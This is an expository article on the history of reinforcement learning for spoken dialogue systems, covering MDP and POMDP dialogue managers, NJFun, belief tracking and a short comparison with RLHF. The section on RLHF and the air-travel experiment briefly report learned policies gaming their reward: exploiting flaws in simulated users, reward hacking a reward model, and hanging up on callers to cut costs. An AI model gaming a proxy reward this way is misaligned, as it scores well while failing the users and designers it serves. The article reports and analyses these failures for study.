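# Reinforcement learning for dialogue systems before large language models

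## Dialogue systems and the basic terms of reinforcement learning

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person, by voice or in text. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores. Around the turn of the century, researchers began using it to let telephone systems learn what to say next from the scores of many conversations, instead of writing the rules by hand. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), this work began at AT&T and Bell Laboratories. By the mid-2010s, other researchers were applying the same idea to neural chatbots. This work preceded the large language models of the 2020s, which developers also train with reinforcement learning, using human judgements of the models' replies.

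### One request through a spoken system

HIS, a restaurant guide that Steve Young's group at Cambridge University described in 2010, shows how a telephone dialogue system of the period worked. A caller says hello, hears a question about food, and asks for an Italian restaurant near the museum. Five components handle that request, one after another.

The speech recogniser turns sound into words, usually producing several guesses, each with a confidence score. The language understanding component then reduces the words to a dialogue act, an abstract description of what the caller did by speaking. Here the act is inform(food=Italian, near=museum). "Food" and "near" are slots, the pieces of information the system needs before it can search its database. The frame of slots goes back to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning program, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it as the dominant industrial design for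 more than thirty years after that.

The dialogue manager then updates its record of the conversation, called the state, and chooses the system's next act. The rule it uses to choose is called the policy. Here the manager finds a match in the database and chooses inform(name="Roma", food=Italian, near=museum). A language generator turns the act into an English sentence recommending Roma, usually by filling in a template, and a speech synthesiser reads the sentence aloud. The caller goes on to ask about the price and the phone number, and the same five components process each question.

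Nearly all the work on telephone dialogue systems used reinforcement learning only to choose the system's next act. Engineers built the speech recogniser, the templates and the voice by other means.

### Why hand-written policies broke

In a conventional system, the policy is a flowchart. A designer draws nodes for the states and actions, and arcs for what a caller might say. The simplest commercial version asks questions until every slot has a value, queries the database and reports the result.

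That would be enough if the system recognised speech correctly. But *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, a 2013 review by Young, Gašić and colleagues, reports that recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, such as public spaces and cars. At those rates, a seven-word request for an Italian near the museum contains one or two wrong words on average. A misheard "the" does no harm. But if the recogniser outputs "Indian" for "Italian", the wrong value goes into the food slot, and the system follows the branch for Indian restaurants because it keeps only one version of what the caller said. The caller can get back only if the designer foresaw the mistake at that node and added an arc for it. Recognisers also make more errors when callers try to correct them, because frustrated people speak louder, stretch their words and exaggerate their pitch.

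Systems usually guard against recognition errors by confirming what they heard, either explicitly, by asking "Is that correct?", or implicitly, by repeating it in the next question. Explicit confirmation makes errors easy to fix, but it is slow and awkward. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common compromise with three thresholds on the recogniser's confidence. Below the lowest threshold, the system rejects the utterance and says it did not understand. Between the lowest and middle thresholds it confirms explicitly, between the middle and highest it confirms implicitly, and above the highest it does not confirm. Someone has to choose these thresholds, and the right values depend on how often the recogniser errs, how patient the callers are and how serious a wrong booking would be. Young and colleagues call flowchart systems expensive to build and often fragile in operation, and this kind of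 tuning is a large part of the reason.

### Choosing an act and choosing every word

A task-oriented system, such as a restaurant guide, helps a user complete a defined task, and somebody can check afterwards whether it did. A chit-chat system converses on any subject, with no task to complete. Hockenmaier makes the same distinction in *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides, and adds that chatbots have had some use in therapy. The distinction matters for learning because checking whether the task was completed gives a score with little extra work, whereas it is much less obvious how to score a pleasant conversation about films.

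The two kinds of system also tended to differ in what the policy chooses. A task-oriented policy picks a dialogue act. HIS had eleven kinds of act, eight of which the system could use. Young and colleagues report that learned policies typically chose among 10 to 30 simplified actions, such as "confirm the food slot". A hand-written rule then inserted the most likely value. Neural chit-chat systems usually generated replies word by word, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible strings of twenty words.

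A badly trained policy over dialogue acts might greet the caller mid-conversation or confirm a value nobody has mentioned, but its sentences will still be decent English because a person wrote the templates. A policy that picks every word can learn to produce text that is no longer English if that raises its reward.

### The restaurant as a Markov decision process

To let a system learn its policy, researchers describe the conversation as a Markov decision process (MDP). The system is the agent, and the environment consists of the caller, the telephone line and the recogniser. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same setup for later neural systems.

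At each turn the system is in some state s, which might record that the food slot holds "Italian", that the recogniser was 70% confident, and that the caller has not confirmed anything. The system takes an action a, which is a dialogue act. The caller responds, and the system moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. According to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, this is best seen as a requirement on the state, which has to record everything in the past that matters for the future. If the state omits that the caller has already turned down the restaurant Roma, the system may well offer it again.

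After each turn the system also receives a reward, a single number. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011), in *Optimisation for POMDP-based Spoken Dialogue Systems*, give the usual scheme for information services: −1 for every turn before the last, then +20 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed. The return is the sum of rewards from a given turn to the end,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

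where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Dialogues are short, so researchers normally set γ to 1. A success in six turns then earns 15, and since callers needed about five or six turns, Gašić and colleagues put the ceiling on the average return at around 15.

A policy π maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its value function V(s) is the return the system can expect from state s if it follows π from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the system first takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

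$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The optimal value of an action in a given state, Q*, is the expected immediate reward plus the value of the states the action leads to, assuming the system acts optimally from then on. The best policy is to take the action with the highest Q* in each state.

An invented example illustrates the equation. The system has heard "Italian" with a 70% chance of being right, and it can either offer Roma at once or confirm the food first. In this example, a caller who gets a wrong offer hangs up, so offering at once has an expected reward of 0.7 × 20 = 14. Confirming takes one turn, which subtracts 1. If the caller says yes, the offer succeeds and earns 20. If the caller says no, the system needs three more turns to correct the error, which leaves 17. Confirming is therefore worth −1 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 17 = 18.1, so the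 system should confirm. The same calculation shows that the system should confirm whenever its confidence is below about 94%, a threshold that a flowchart designer had to guess.

The confidence level at which the system stops confirming also depends on the reward. If the penalty is 2 points per turn instead of 1, this level is about 86%, and the system makes more wrong offers. That increase is an unintended effect of changing the penalty, which was meant to represent the caller's patience.

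Real systems have too many states for this calculation. Young and colleagues put the number in even a moderately sized system above 10^10, so researchers compress the state and approximate Q. Because the system never knows for certain what the caller said, many researchers also replaced the single state with a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the dialogue might be in. This makes the MDP a partially observable MDP, the POMDP in the title of Young and colleagues' review.

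### Learning from conversations

The transition probabilities are unknown in practice because they describe how people behave, so the system has to learn from experience. The most direct way is to hold many dialogues, record the return that followed each action in each state, and average those returns to estimate Q.

A dialogue system needs to explore, because if it always takes the action with the best estimate so far, it may never learn that a neglected action is better. The common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the system acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best current estimate. Training typically starts with a large ε and gradually reduces it. The random actions sometimes produce inappropriate responses to users.

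Learning is on-policy when the dialogues come from the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from another policy, as with recordings of calls handled by an old flowchart system. Off-policy learning avoids experimenting on callers. To correct for the mismatch between policies, an algorithm can multiply each recorded return by the dialogue's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This can't make up for actions the old system never took. If it always confirmed what it heard, its recordings contain no evidence of how callers respond when a system doesn't confirm. Young and colleagues note that it is hard to find recordings varied enough to train a policy very different from the one that produced them.

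Policy gradient methods skip the choice of action by Q and adjust the policy itself. The policy is a formula with weights θ that gives each action a probability. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, runs N dialogues and estimates the direction in which to move the weights:

$$\nabla R(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t^n \mid s_t^n;\theta)\,\big(R_n - B\big)$$

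R_n is the return of dialogue n, and B is a baseline, for example the average return so far. The gradient of log π points towards weights that make the chosen act more probable, and the update multiplies it by R_n − B. If the baseline is 10, a dialogue that earned 16 has a multiplier of 6, which makes all of its acts more likely. A dialogue that failed after eight turns and earned −7 has a multiplier of −17, which makes all of its acts less likely, including any good questions. The estimate is therefore noisy, and the method needs a lot of dialogues. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, and the system can improve without a model of the caller.

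According to Young and colleagues, training a real-world dialogue system with the standard methods takes on the order of 100,000 dialogues. That is far more than volunteers will supply, so most researchers trained their systems against a user simulator, a program that plays the caller.

### The later method, and the question it raises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these methods to a large language model that can already write fluent text. Annotators read two of the model's answers to the same query and pick the one they prefer, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They fit it to predict the annotators' choices, taking the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ to be σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where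 the logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If y₁ scores 1 point higher than y₂, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 73%. Next, a policy gradient algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small, changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers subtract a KL penalty from the score, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. They do so because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says the penalty stops the policy from straying too far from where it began.

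In systems like the restaurant one, an engineer usually wrote the reward as a formula, whereas in RLHF it is a model that developers fit to people's choices. The restaurant system also plans across turns, giving up a point now for a confirmation that leads to more reward later. RLHF commonly treats the prompt as the only state and the entire reply as a single action, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, so the return is a single reward. Accounts of RLHF's history usually place its origins outside dialogue research. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to a 2017 proposal by Christiano and colleagues, which Ouyang and colleagues adapted in 2022.

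RLHF still seems to have problems similar to those of the older method. Young and colleagues warn that policy optimisation is very good at finding inconsistencies in a simulated user and exploiting them for reward, so a policy can do well in simulation but poorly with real callers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and overoptimisation among the problems of RLHF, where a reward model replaces the person much as the simulator once did. In both cases the result can be a degenerate policy, which scores well but does not do what its designers wanted. Later researchers may have inherited the problem or run into it independently, or two different problems may share a description. So for each part of the older method, especially the reward and the simulator, the question is which of its problems reappear in RLHF and which of these explanations applies.

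## Dialogue as a Markov decision process: the first learned strategies

In the late 1990s Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert, of AT&T, proposed a new way to build dialogue systems, in which the designer defines a numerical score for how good a dialogue is and an algorithm searches for the policy with the best expected score. Their *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies* (1998) introduced the idea with some preliminary results, and *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) gave a fuller version.

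They start from the observation that any dialogue system, even a flowchart, has states, actions and a rule for choosing among the actions, which makes it a sequential decision process. It becomes an MDP if the state has the Markov property and the cost of a dialogue is the sum of the costs of its steps. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, lists several other proposals from 1993 onwards to treat the choice of what to say as an optimisation problem, and says that the obstacle in 1993 was the lack of an agreed way to score a finished dialogue.

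Levin and colleagues rejected supervised learning, which would have trained a program to copy a competent agent from recorded conversations, because each choice in a dialogue changes what comes next. Suppose the recorded agents always asked for the destination first, but the trained program, through a small error, asks for the airline. Once the caller answers, the conversation is in a state that never occurs in the recordings. With no example to follow, the program's next choice is likely to be worse, which takes it further from the recorded conversations. A program that learns by conversing reaches such states itself and learns how good they are. But it needs someone to converse with, so Levin and colleagues wrote a second program to simulate the caller.

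### The air-travel experiment

They tested on ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, a task in which people ask a database about flights. The state was a set of templates holding the caller's requests and the database's results. The system could greet the caller, ask for a further constraint such as the airline, ask the caller to relax a constraint, query the database, read out the results, or close the dialogue. It had no instructions about when to take each action.

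What it had was a cost to minimise, with four terms:

$$C = W_i N_i + W_r N_r + W_o f(N_o) + W_s F$$

N_i is the number of turns, and N_r is the number of records the system fetched from the database. The function f(N_o) is the penalty for presenting N_o records to the caller, which is zero for a handful of flights and climbs steeply beyond that because a caller can't take in forty flights by telephone. F is 1 if the dialogue ends without giving the caller any data and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the weights W, which set how much each term matters.

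The simulated user responded to each system action at random, according to fixed probabilities such as how likely a caller is to volunteer a given number of constraints after the greeting or to accept a different airline. The learning method was Monte Carlo with exploring starts, in which each simulated dialogue begins with a randomly chosen state and action and then follows the best policy found so far. After each batch of dialogues, or epoch, the algorithm updates its average costs and switches to the action with the lowest average cost in each state. Random starts guarantee that every action is tried, but they require a simulator because a conversation with a real caller can't begin in the middle.

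The system explored 111 states over the whole run, and its policy went through recognisable stages. It first learned to hang up at once, because the cost function penalises both long dialogues and failures. If, for illustration, each turn added 1 and failure added 10, hanging up immediately would total 11, while a dialogue that wandered for eight turns and then failed would total 18. Hanging up remains the best policy the system has found until it discovers a sequence of actions that ends with flights for the caller. Next it learned to greet the caller, run whatever query the caller made and read out the answer. After that it learned to ask for constraints when too many flights matched and to relax them when none did.

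The policy had settled by the 23rd epoch. Under the final policy, the system greets the caller, asks questions until it has the origin, destination and airline, and then queries the database. If no flights match, it offers to drop the airline requirement. If too many match, it asks for another detail, such as the departure time. It then reads out the flights and ends the dialogue.

From four cost terms, the algorithm learned a sensible flowchart that a competent designer might well have written. The result is appealing, but it calls for caution because the algorithm learned from a simulated caller whose habits the researchers had programmed themselves. The work also did not address recognition errors, the main reason that real flowcharts broke. *Fast Reinforcement Learning of Dialog Strategies* (2000) extended the AT&T work to speech the system mishears.

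### NJFun: learning from callers

Satinder Singh, Diane Litman, Michael Kearns and Marilyn Walker, also at AT&T, trained their system, NJFun, on conversations with people instead of a simulator (*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, 2002). NJFun told callers about things to do in New Jersey and needed to fill three slots: the type of activity, the town and the time of day.

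Data from human callers were scarce, so the researchers kept the learning problem small. NJFun tracked 14 variables to run a call, but its learning algorithm used only seven features: whether the system had greeted the caller, which slot it was working on, the recogniser's confidence (or whether the caller had confirmed), whether the slot had a value, how many times the system had asked for it, what kind of answer the recogniser was set to expect, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. Only 62 combinations could occur in practice.

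The designers fixed the action in 20 of those states. In each of the other 42, the learner had two options. Depending on the state, it chose either how open a question to ask or whether to confirm a value before moving on. "How may I help you?" lets callers say everything at once, but the recogniser has to handle almost any reply, whereas "Please say the name of the town" gets a narrower answer that the recogniser handles better. Two options in each of 42 states make 2^42 possible policies, about 4.4 trillion.

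For training, 54 AT&T employees uninvolved in the project telephoned NJFun from their offices to carry out six set tasks, such as finding a morning winetasting near Lambertville. The system chose at random between two options in each of the 42 choice states. Each of the resulting 311 dialogues earned +1 if the system queried the database with exactly the three values in the task description, and −1 otherwise.

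The researchers then built an MDP from the recordings by counting. The estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is the number of times that transition occurred, divided by the number of times the system took a in s. Using these estimates, they solved the Bellman equation by value iteration, which starts with arbitrary Q-values and repeatedly recomputes each one from the current values of the states the action leads to, until the Q-values stop changing.

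Three hundred dialogues can provide evidence about trillions of policies because the method scores 84 pairs of state and action instead of whole policies. Every dialogue adds evidence about each pair it passes through. Choosing actions at random spread that evidence fairly well. In the opening state, for example, 155 calls had the directive greeting and 156 had the open one. Only eight states, all near the end of a call, had fewer than ten visits.

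The learned policy opens with "How may I help you?" and asks more directed questions if that fails. When it does, the policy asks for the activity with a strictly closed question, but usually asks for the town with one that also lets the caller give the time. Singh and colleagues said they would not have predicted this pattern. The policy confirms answers mainly when the recogniser's confidence is low, but the confidence at which it stops confirming varies by slot and with how the call has gone.

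Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to a version of NJFun that ran the learned policy. The completion rate rose from 52% in training to 64% (p = 0.059, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05). A measure that gave partial credit when slots were missing also improved (p = 0.029).

The learned system raised task completion, which the researchers had optimised, but callers' opinions did not improve. Their willingness to use NJFun regularly fell from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale, and their spoken verdicts from 0.18 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Answers to three other survey questions barely changed, and none of the five changes was statistically significant. Callers of the learned system gave fewer extreme answers in both directions, which the researchers could not explain. Callers' satisfaction seems to have depended on things other than task completion.

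The gain was also uneven. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on callers' last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on their first two, though that drop could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suits people who have learned how to talk to the system. That may be right, but callers did the six tasks in a prescribed order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of particular tasks.

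### Better than what?

The 52% baseline came from a system that chose at random. Lemon, Georgila and Henderson objected to this baseline in 2006 in *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*. The NJFun team, Litman, Kearns and colleagues, had already acknowledged the problem in *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management*. They wrote that the best hand-designed policy would be a more standard baseline, but that there was no agreement, even among themselves, on what that policy was.

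*Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) compared the learned policy with five others that were common in the literature or had been suggested by system designers. To avoid building and testing several rival systems, it estimated each policy's performance from the training data. Because NJFun had chosen its actions at random, some of the 311 dialogues happened to match every choice that a given fixed policy would have made. Averaging the rewards of those dialogues gives an unbiased estimate for that policy, and the estimated MDP gives a second estimate.

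| Policy | Matching training dialogues | Their average reward | Value in the estimated MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 12 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Open questions, always confirm | 11 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Closed questions, never confirm | 11 | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mixed questions | 13 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Open questions, never confirm | 15 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Closed questions, always confirm | 5 | −0.60 | 0.01 |

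The learned policy beat four of the five other policies at or near the 0.05 significance level. Its lead over the fifth, which asks open questions and always confirms, was not significant. The fifth is also the policy it most resembles.

This comparison favours the learned policy. The algorithm chose it because it looked good in these same 311 dialogues, so its figures include any luck that helped it there, whereas the designers chose the other five policies without looking at the data. The learned policy's MDP value of 0.53 corresponds to a completion rate of about 77%, but in the later test calls the completion rate with new callers was 64%, an average reward of 0.27. The always-confirm policy also averaged 0.27 in its eleven training dialogues. Eleven dialogues are far too few to show that the two policies are equally good, but the results don't show that learning beat the best standard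 policy either. They do support the weaker claim that, starting from random behaviour, the method used 311 calls to find a policy about as good as the best one experts had suggested.

The NJFun team checked the estimated MDP by drawing 1,000 policies at random and comparing each one's value in the MDP with its average reward over matching dialogues. The correlation was 0.31, and it rose to 0.5 among the 369 policies with the most matching dialogues. The MDP's values therefore distinguished better policies from worse ones in general. They are less reliable for the top-ranked policy, because optimisation tends to select policies that the model overrates.

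*Estimating the Reliability of MDP Policies* (Tetreault, Bohus and Litman, 2007) gave a clearer picture of how large the error can be in estimates like NJFun's 0.53, which was reported without a confidence interval. The researchers took an MDP estimated from 100 dialogues with a tutoring program, drew 1,000 sets of transition probabilities that could plausibly have produced the observed transition counts, and recomputed the value of the learned policy under each set. On a scale from −100 to 100, one policy with an estimated value of 32 had a 95% interval from −5 to 60. A policy learned with different state features had an estimated value of 43, with an interval from 28 to 59.

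Lemon and colleagues compared a learned policy with a hand-written one, as the objection requires. Eighteen people held 180 dialogues with a tourist information system, half under each policy. Participants judged that they had found what they wanted in 81.8% of dialogues with the learned policy and 67.6% with the hand-written one, and the learned dialogues were about three turns shorter. Again, user preference did not differ significantly. The learned policy's main tactic was to skip a slot that was causing trouble, whereas the hand-written policy kept returning to it. Skipping slots did little harm here because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so even a vague query returned a short list. Lemon and colleagues accept that a better hand-written policy could do the same, but point out that learning revealed the tactic.

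### What the restrictions bought and cost

Levin's learner was free to hang up on a caller as its first action, and in simulation it did. Singh and colleagues cite this as a case to rule out, because NJFun would explore with real callers. They allowed a choice only where competent designers might disagree, and worded every prompt so that any sequence of random choices still made a coherent conversation. Walker followed the same rule with ELVIS, a system that read out email by telephone. It explored only where the best choice was not obvious, and it chose its style of initiative once per call to avoid confusing people. ELVIS learned from 219 dialogues, with a reward that Walker had fitted to users' satisfaction ratings. In a test with six new users, its learned policy beat the exploratory policy it was learned from, as NJFun's had.

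Restricting the actions made it possible to learn from real callers, because it kept the training calls usable and concentrated the data on the choices the designers were unsure about. It also meant that the learner could only choose among options its designers were already considering. NJFun always asked for activity, town and time in that order, asked for each at most twice, and could not confirm a value implicitly by repeating it in the next question. If the best policy needed any of these to change, no number of calls would have revealed it. The air-travel learner did not train on real callers, so it could work out for itself when to ask, query the database and stop.

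NJFun's designers could delete the bad options because they had only 84 to review. A language model has too many possible replies to review this way, so developers who use RLHF rely on a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting behaviour.

A hand-picked state can also omit information the policy needs. In earlier work on TOOT, a train timetable system, *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* by Singh, Kearns and colleagues used a state that recorded which details the system had obtained and whether the caller had confirmed all of them together, but not confirmations of single details. If the system confirmed only the departure city, the state did not change, so a policy that chose that action would repeat it forever. The learned policy happened to avoid this loop. Choosing among several sets of features by their predicted reward does not solve the problem, because values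 computed from different state definitions are not comparable.

Seven features also could not capture everything that mattered in a call. NJFun's state included a confidence level for the value the recogniser had reported, but not what else the caller might have said. For this reason, Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their MDP is at best an approximation and that a POMDP would often be the better model.

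## Acting on uncertain speech input: POMDP dialogue managers

Like most MDP managers, NJFun left out the recogniser's other guesses, and Young and colleagues say this is why work on such managers lost momentum. Researchers already knew that a POMDP would account for those guesses, but they thought it needed too much computation for a real system. During the 2000s they found approximations that made it practical.

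### What a single best guess leaves out

A speech recogniser produces a ranked list of guesses, called an N-best list. A typical MDP manager acts on the first entry and discards the rest. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that in AT&T's commercial systems the first entry was right for 92.1% of answers to yes/no questions, 77.6% of answers naming a city and state, and 77.7% of answers to "How may I help you?" When the first entry is wrong, the correct reading is further down the list about half the time. Adjusting the confidence threshold for accepting an entry doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold accepts some errors and rejects some correct readings.

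A single speech recognition error can disrupt a whole call. In a conversation with Communicator, a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University, the caller gave their name and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system asked whether they wanted Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece. The caller said "neither", was asked again, and settled for Georgia. The system then offered a flight from Athens, and the caller had to start over.

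Systems also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct input. Suppose a caller says the same thing twice, and the recogniser gets it right both times but with low confidence. A system that rejects anything scoring under 0.40 discards both results, although two weak results that agree are better evidence than one.

Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, proposed a different kind of state, one that represents what the user wants, which the system never observes and has to infer. Under the same noise, their POMDP manager made fewer mistakes than an MDP manager, and its policy adjusted as recognition got worse. Williams and Young (2007), in *Partially observable Markov decision processes for spoken dialog systems*, turned the idea into a general framework. They pointed out that a POMDP combines three techniques developers had used separately to handle recognition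 errors: tracking several hypotheses about the dialogue in parallel, using confidence scores turn by turn, and planning automatically.

### Updating the belief

The belief state b assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. After the system takes action a and receives an observation o from the recogniser, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \eta\, P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability that the dialogue is now in state s′, before the system takes the new speech input into account. P(o | s′, a) is the probability that the recogniser would produce this output if s′ were the true state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The system applies this update, which is Bayes' rule, once per turn.

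Suppose a caller wants either Chinese or Indian food, and the system starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. The recogniser outputs "Chinese" with probability 0.6 if the caller wants Chinese food and 0.3 if the caller wants Indian. The caller's goal doesn't change, so the sum in the belief update leaves the belief as it was. When the recogniser outputs "Chinese", the system multiplies 0.5 by 0.6 to get 0.30, and 0.5 by 0.3 to get 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 0.45, gives 0.67 for Chinese and 0.33 for Indian. If the recogniser outputs "Chinese" again, the products are 0.40 and 0.10, and the belief in Chinese rises to 0.80. Each "Chinese" output doubles the odds that the caller wants Chinese food, so the system can become confident after several repetitions even though no single output is reliable.

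In the invented restaurant example from the first section, the system should confirm whenever its confidence is below about 94%. It would take four readings of "Chinese" to reach that level, and a confirmation is much quicker. Suppose the system asks "Chinese food, is that right?", and the recogniser outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 if the caller wants Chinese and 0.05 if not. One "yes" then raises a belief of 0.80 to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.01), or about 99%. After a different question, "yes" would carry no information about food, so the formula includes the system's action.

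With a belief state, a recognition error does less damage. If the recogniser outputs "Chinese" twice and then "Indian", and its error rates are the same in both directions, the belief in Chinese falls from 0.80 back to 0.67. The designer doesn't need to write a correction branch, because the system has kept Indian as a possibility throughout.

### Goal, act and history

Williams and Young split the hidden state into three parts: the user's goal g, the user's last act u (what the caller really said), and the dialogue history h, which records such things as whether the system has confirmed a slot. With a few independence assumptions, the update becomes

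$$b'(g',u',h') = \eta\, P(o\mid u')\, P(u'\mid g',a) \sum_{g} P(g'\mid g,a) \sum_{h} P(h'\mid g',u',h,a)\, b(g,h)$$

P(o | u′) models the recogniser's errors. P(u′ | g′, a) is the probability that a caller with goal g′ would say u′ in reply to the system's last act, a. P(g′ | g, a) allows for the caller's goal to change, and the last term updates the record of the conversation.

The caller model can outweigh the recogniser's ranking. If the system has asked for a destination and the recogniser ranks some other reading above "to Boston", the update can still favour "to Boston", because callers usually answer the question. The recogniser's scores estimate the probability of an act given the sound, P(u | o), but the formula needs the reverse, P(o | u). Treating the two as proportional assumes that every act is equally likely beforehand. This assumption is false, but Williams argues that the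 error is small because the caller model already accounts for which acts are likely.

A POMDP dialogue manager also needs estimates of all these probabilities. Williams says that a few hundred recorded dialogues or fewer are generally enough to produce them. For a robot that people told to walk around and carry objects, Lison (2013), in *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, reduced the data needed further by writing the user model as rules. Under one rule, if the system asks the user to confirm something the user doesn't want, the user denies it with some probability, which the program learns. Six rules with 14 unknown probabilities replaced a model with 228, and in simulation most of the 14 estimates settled within a handful of dialogues.

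Early tests were small. In one that Williams describes, a caller books travel between three cities. There are 6 possible goals, 9 histories, 18 user acts and a marker for whether it is the first turn, which makes 1,944 states. The test compared a POMDP manager with an MDP manager that kept one hypothesis about the goal and updated it with each new recognition result. Both managers did worse as simulated recognition errors increased, but the POMDP manager's lead grew.

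### Why an exact solution is impossible

For larger tasks, even the belief update requires too much computation. With four slots of 1,000 values each, there are 10^12 possible goals and about as many user acts. A direct update goes through every combination of old and new goals and acts, about 10^48 steps per turn.

Finding the best policy is harder still, because the policy has to cover every possible belief. In the restaurant example, which has two goals, the belief is a single number p, the probability that the caller wants Chinese food. Offering a Chinese restaurant at once is worth 20p, and confirming first is worth 16 + 3p. Plotted against p, each value is a straight line, and the best policy chooses the option whose line is highest at the current p. Longer plans add more lines, and with more goals the lines become planes in many dimensions.

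Young (2010), in *Intelligent human interaction*, worked out an exact policy for a phone app with only three states, in which the user swipes to scroll forward, scroll back or delete a photo. The policy consists of three planes when the app never misreads a swipe and about 37,000 when it misreads 60% of them.

### Grouping goals or separating slots

The Hidden Information State (HIS) model, used in the restaurant guide in the first section, makes the update smaller by grouping goals. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues call these groups partitions in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*. All goals start in one partition, and the system splits a partition only when someone mentions a value that separates its members.

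Williams gives an example from a system that dials people by name. The recogniser has returned "Jason", so there are two partitions, people called Jason and everyone else. The next N-best list has "Wilson" with a score of 0.6 and "Williams" with 0.1. The system splits its partitions on both surnames, which makes six. Jason Williams is ten times as likely as Jason Wilson before anyone speaks, so the belief in Jason Williams after the update is 62%, even though the recogniser scored "Wilson" six times as high. The system then merges unlikely partitions until the number is within a fixed limit, which is three in the example. The computation needed for an update therefore depends on the number of partitions and hardly at all on the number of people in the directory.

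BUDS (Bayesian Update of Dialogue State; Thomson and Young, 2010) instead gives each slot its own probability distribution in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. In a simple tourist version, food and area each depend on the type of venue but not on each other, even though a real town has more restaurants in the centre. The program updates the slots with loopy belief propagation, an approximate method that passes messages along the links. To reduce computation, it groups all the values that have not come up in the conversation and updates them as one.

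Partitions preserve relationships between slots, such as the one between first name and surname, but assume that the caller's goal stays mostly fixed. BUDS handles callers who change their minds better, but it can represent only a limited number of relationships. According to Williams, no method in 2010 could handle changing goals, related slots and unlimited values together.

### Summary space

These approximations make it possible to track the belief, but there are still too many possible beliefs and actions for the policy to handle. Researchers dealt with this by tracking the full belief but giving the policy only a summary of it. For example, a weather service that covers N cities can ask for the city, confirm any one of the N cities, or report the weather for any one of them, which makes 1 + 2N actions. Only the most likely city is worth confirming or reporting, so three actions are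 enough. The choice among them depends mostly on how likely that city is. If the policy chooses "confirm", a fixed rule fills in the most likely city, such as Seattle.

BUDS summarises each slot by the probabilities of its two most likely values, rounded to the nearest of a few preset points. In the worked example, the probabilities of 0.80 for Chinese and 0.20 for Indian fall exactly on one of these points. The policy's input also includes whether the current request matches no venues, one, a few or many. The input omits that the second most likely food is Indian, but this rarely matters for deciding whether to confirm.

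Young and colleagues report that a typical system used 5 to 25 such features, usually chosen by hand. A designer could therefore still leave out something the policy needed, as with the TOOT timetable system. This does less damage here, though, because the system keeps the full belief outside the summary and continues to update it.

### What tracking contributed and what learning contributed

A POMDP manager combines belief tracking with a learned policy, and either can be used without the other. Thomson and Young tested all four combinations on a tourist information task with 47 venues. Two of their managers were conventional, one with a hand-written policy and one with a learned policy. Both recorded each slot as unknown, known or confirmed, and used only the recogniser's first entry, without its score. A colleague had built them and worked hard to make them competitive. The other two managers,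 called BUDS, tracked beliefs. The hand-written BUDS policy accepted a value above a probability of 0.8, confirmed it above 0.5, asked again below 0.4, and otherwise asked the caller to choose between the top two. The learned BUDS policy was trained on 250,000 simulated dialogues.

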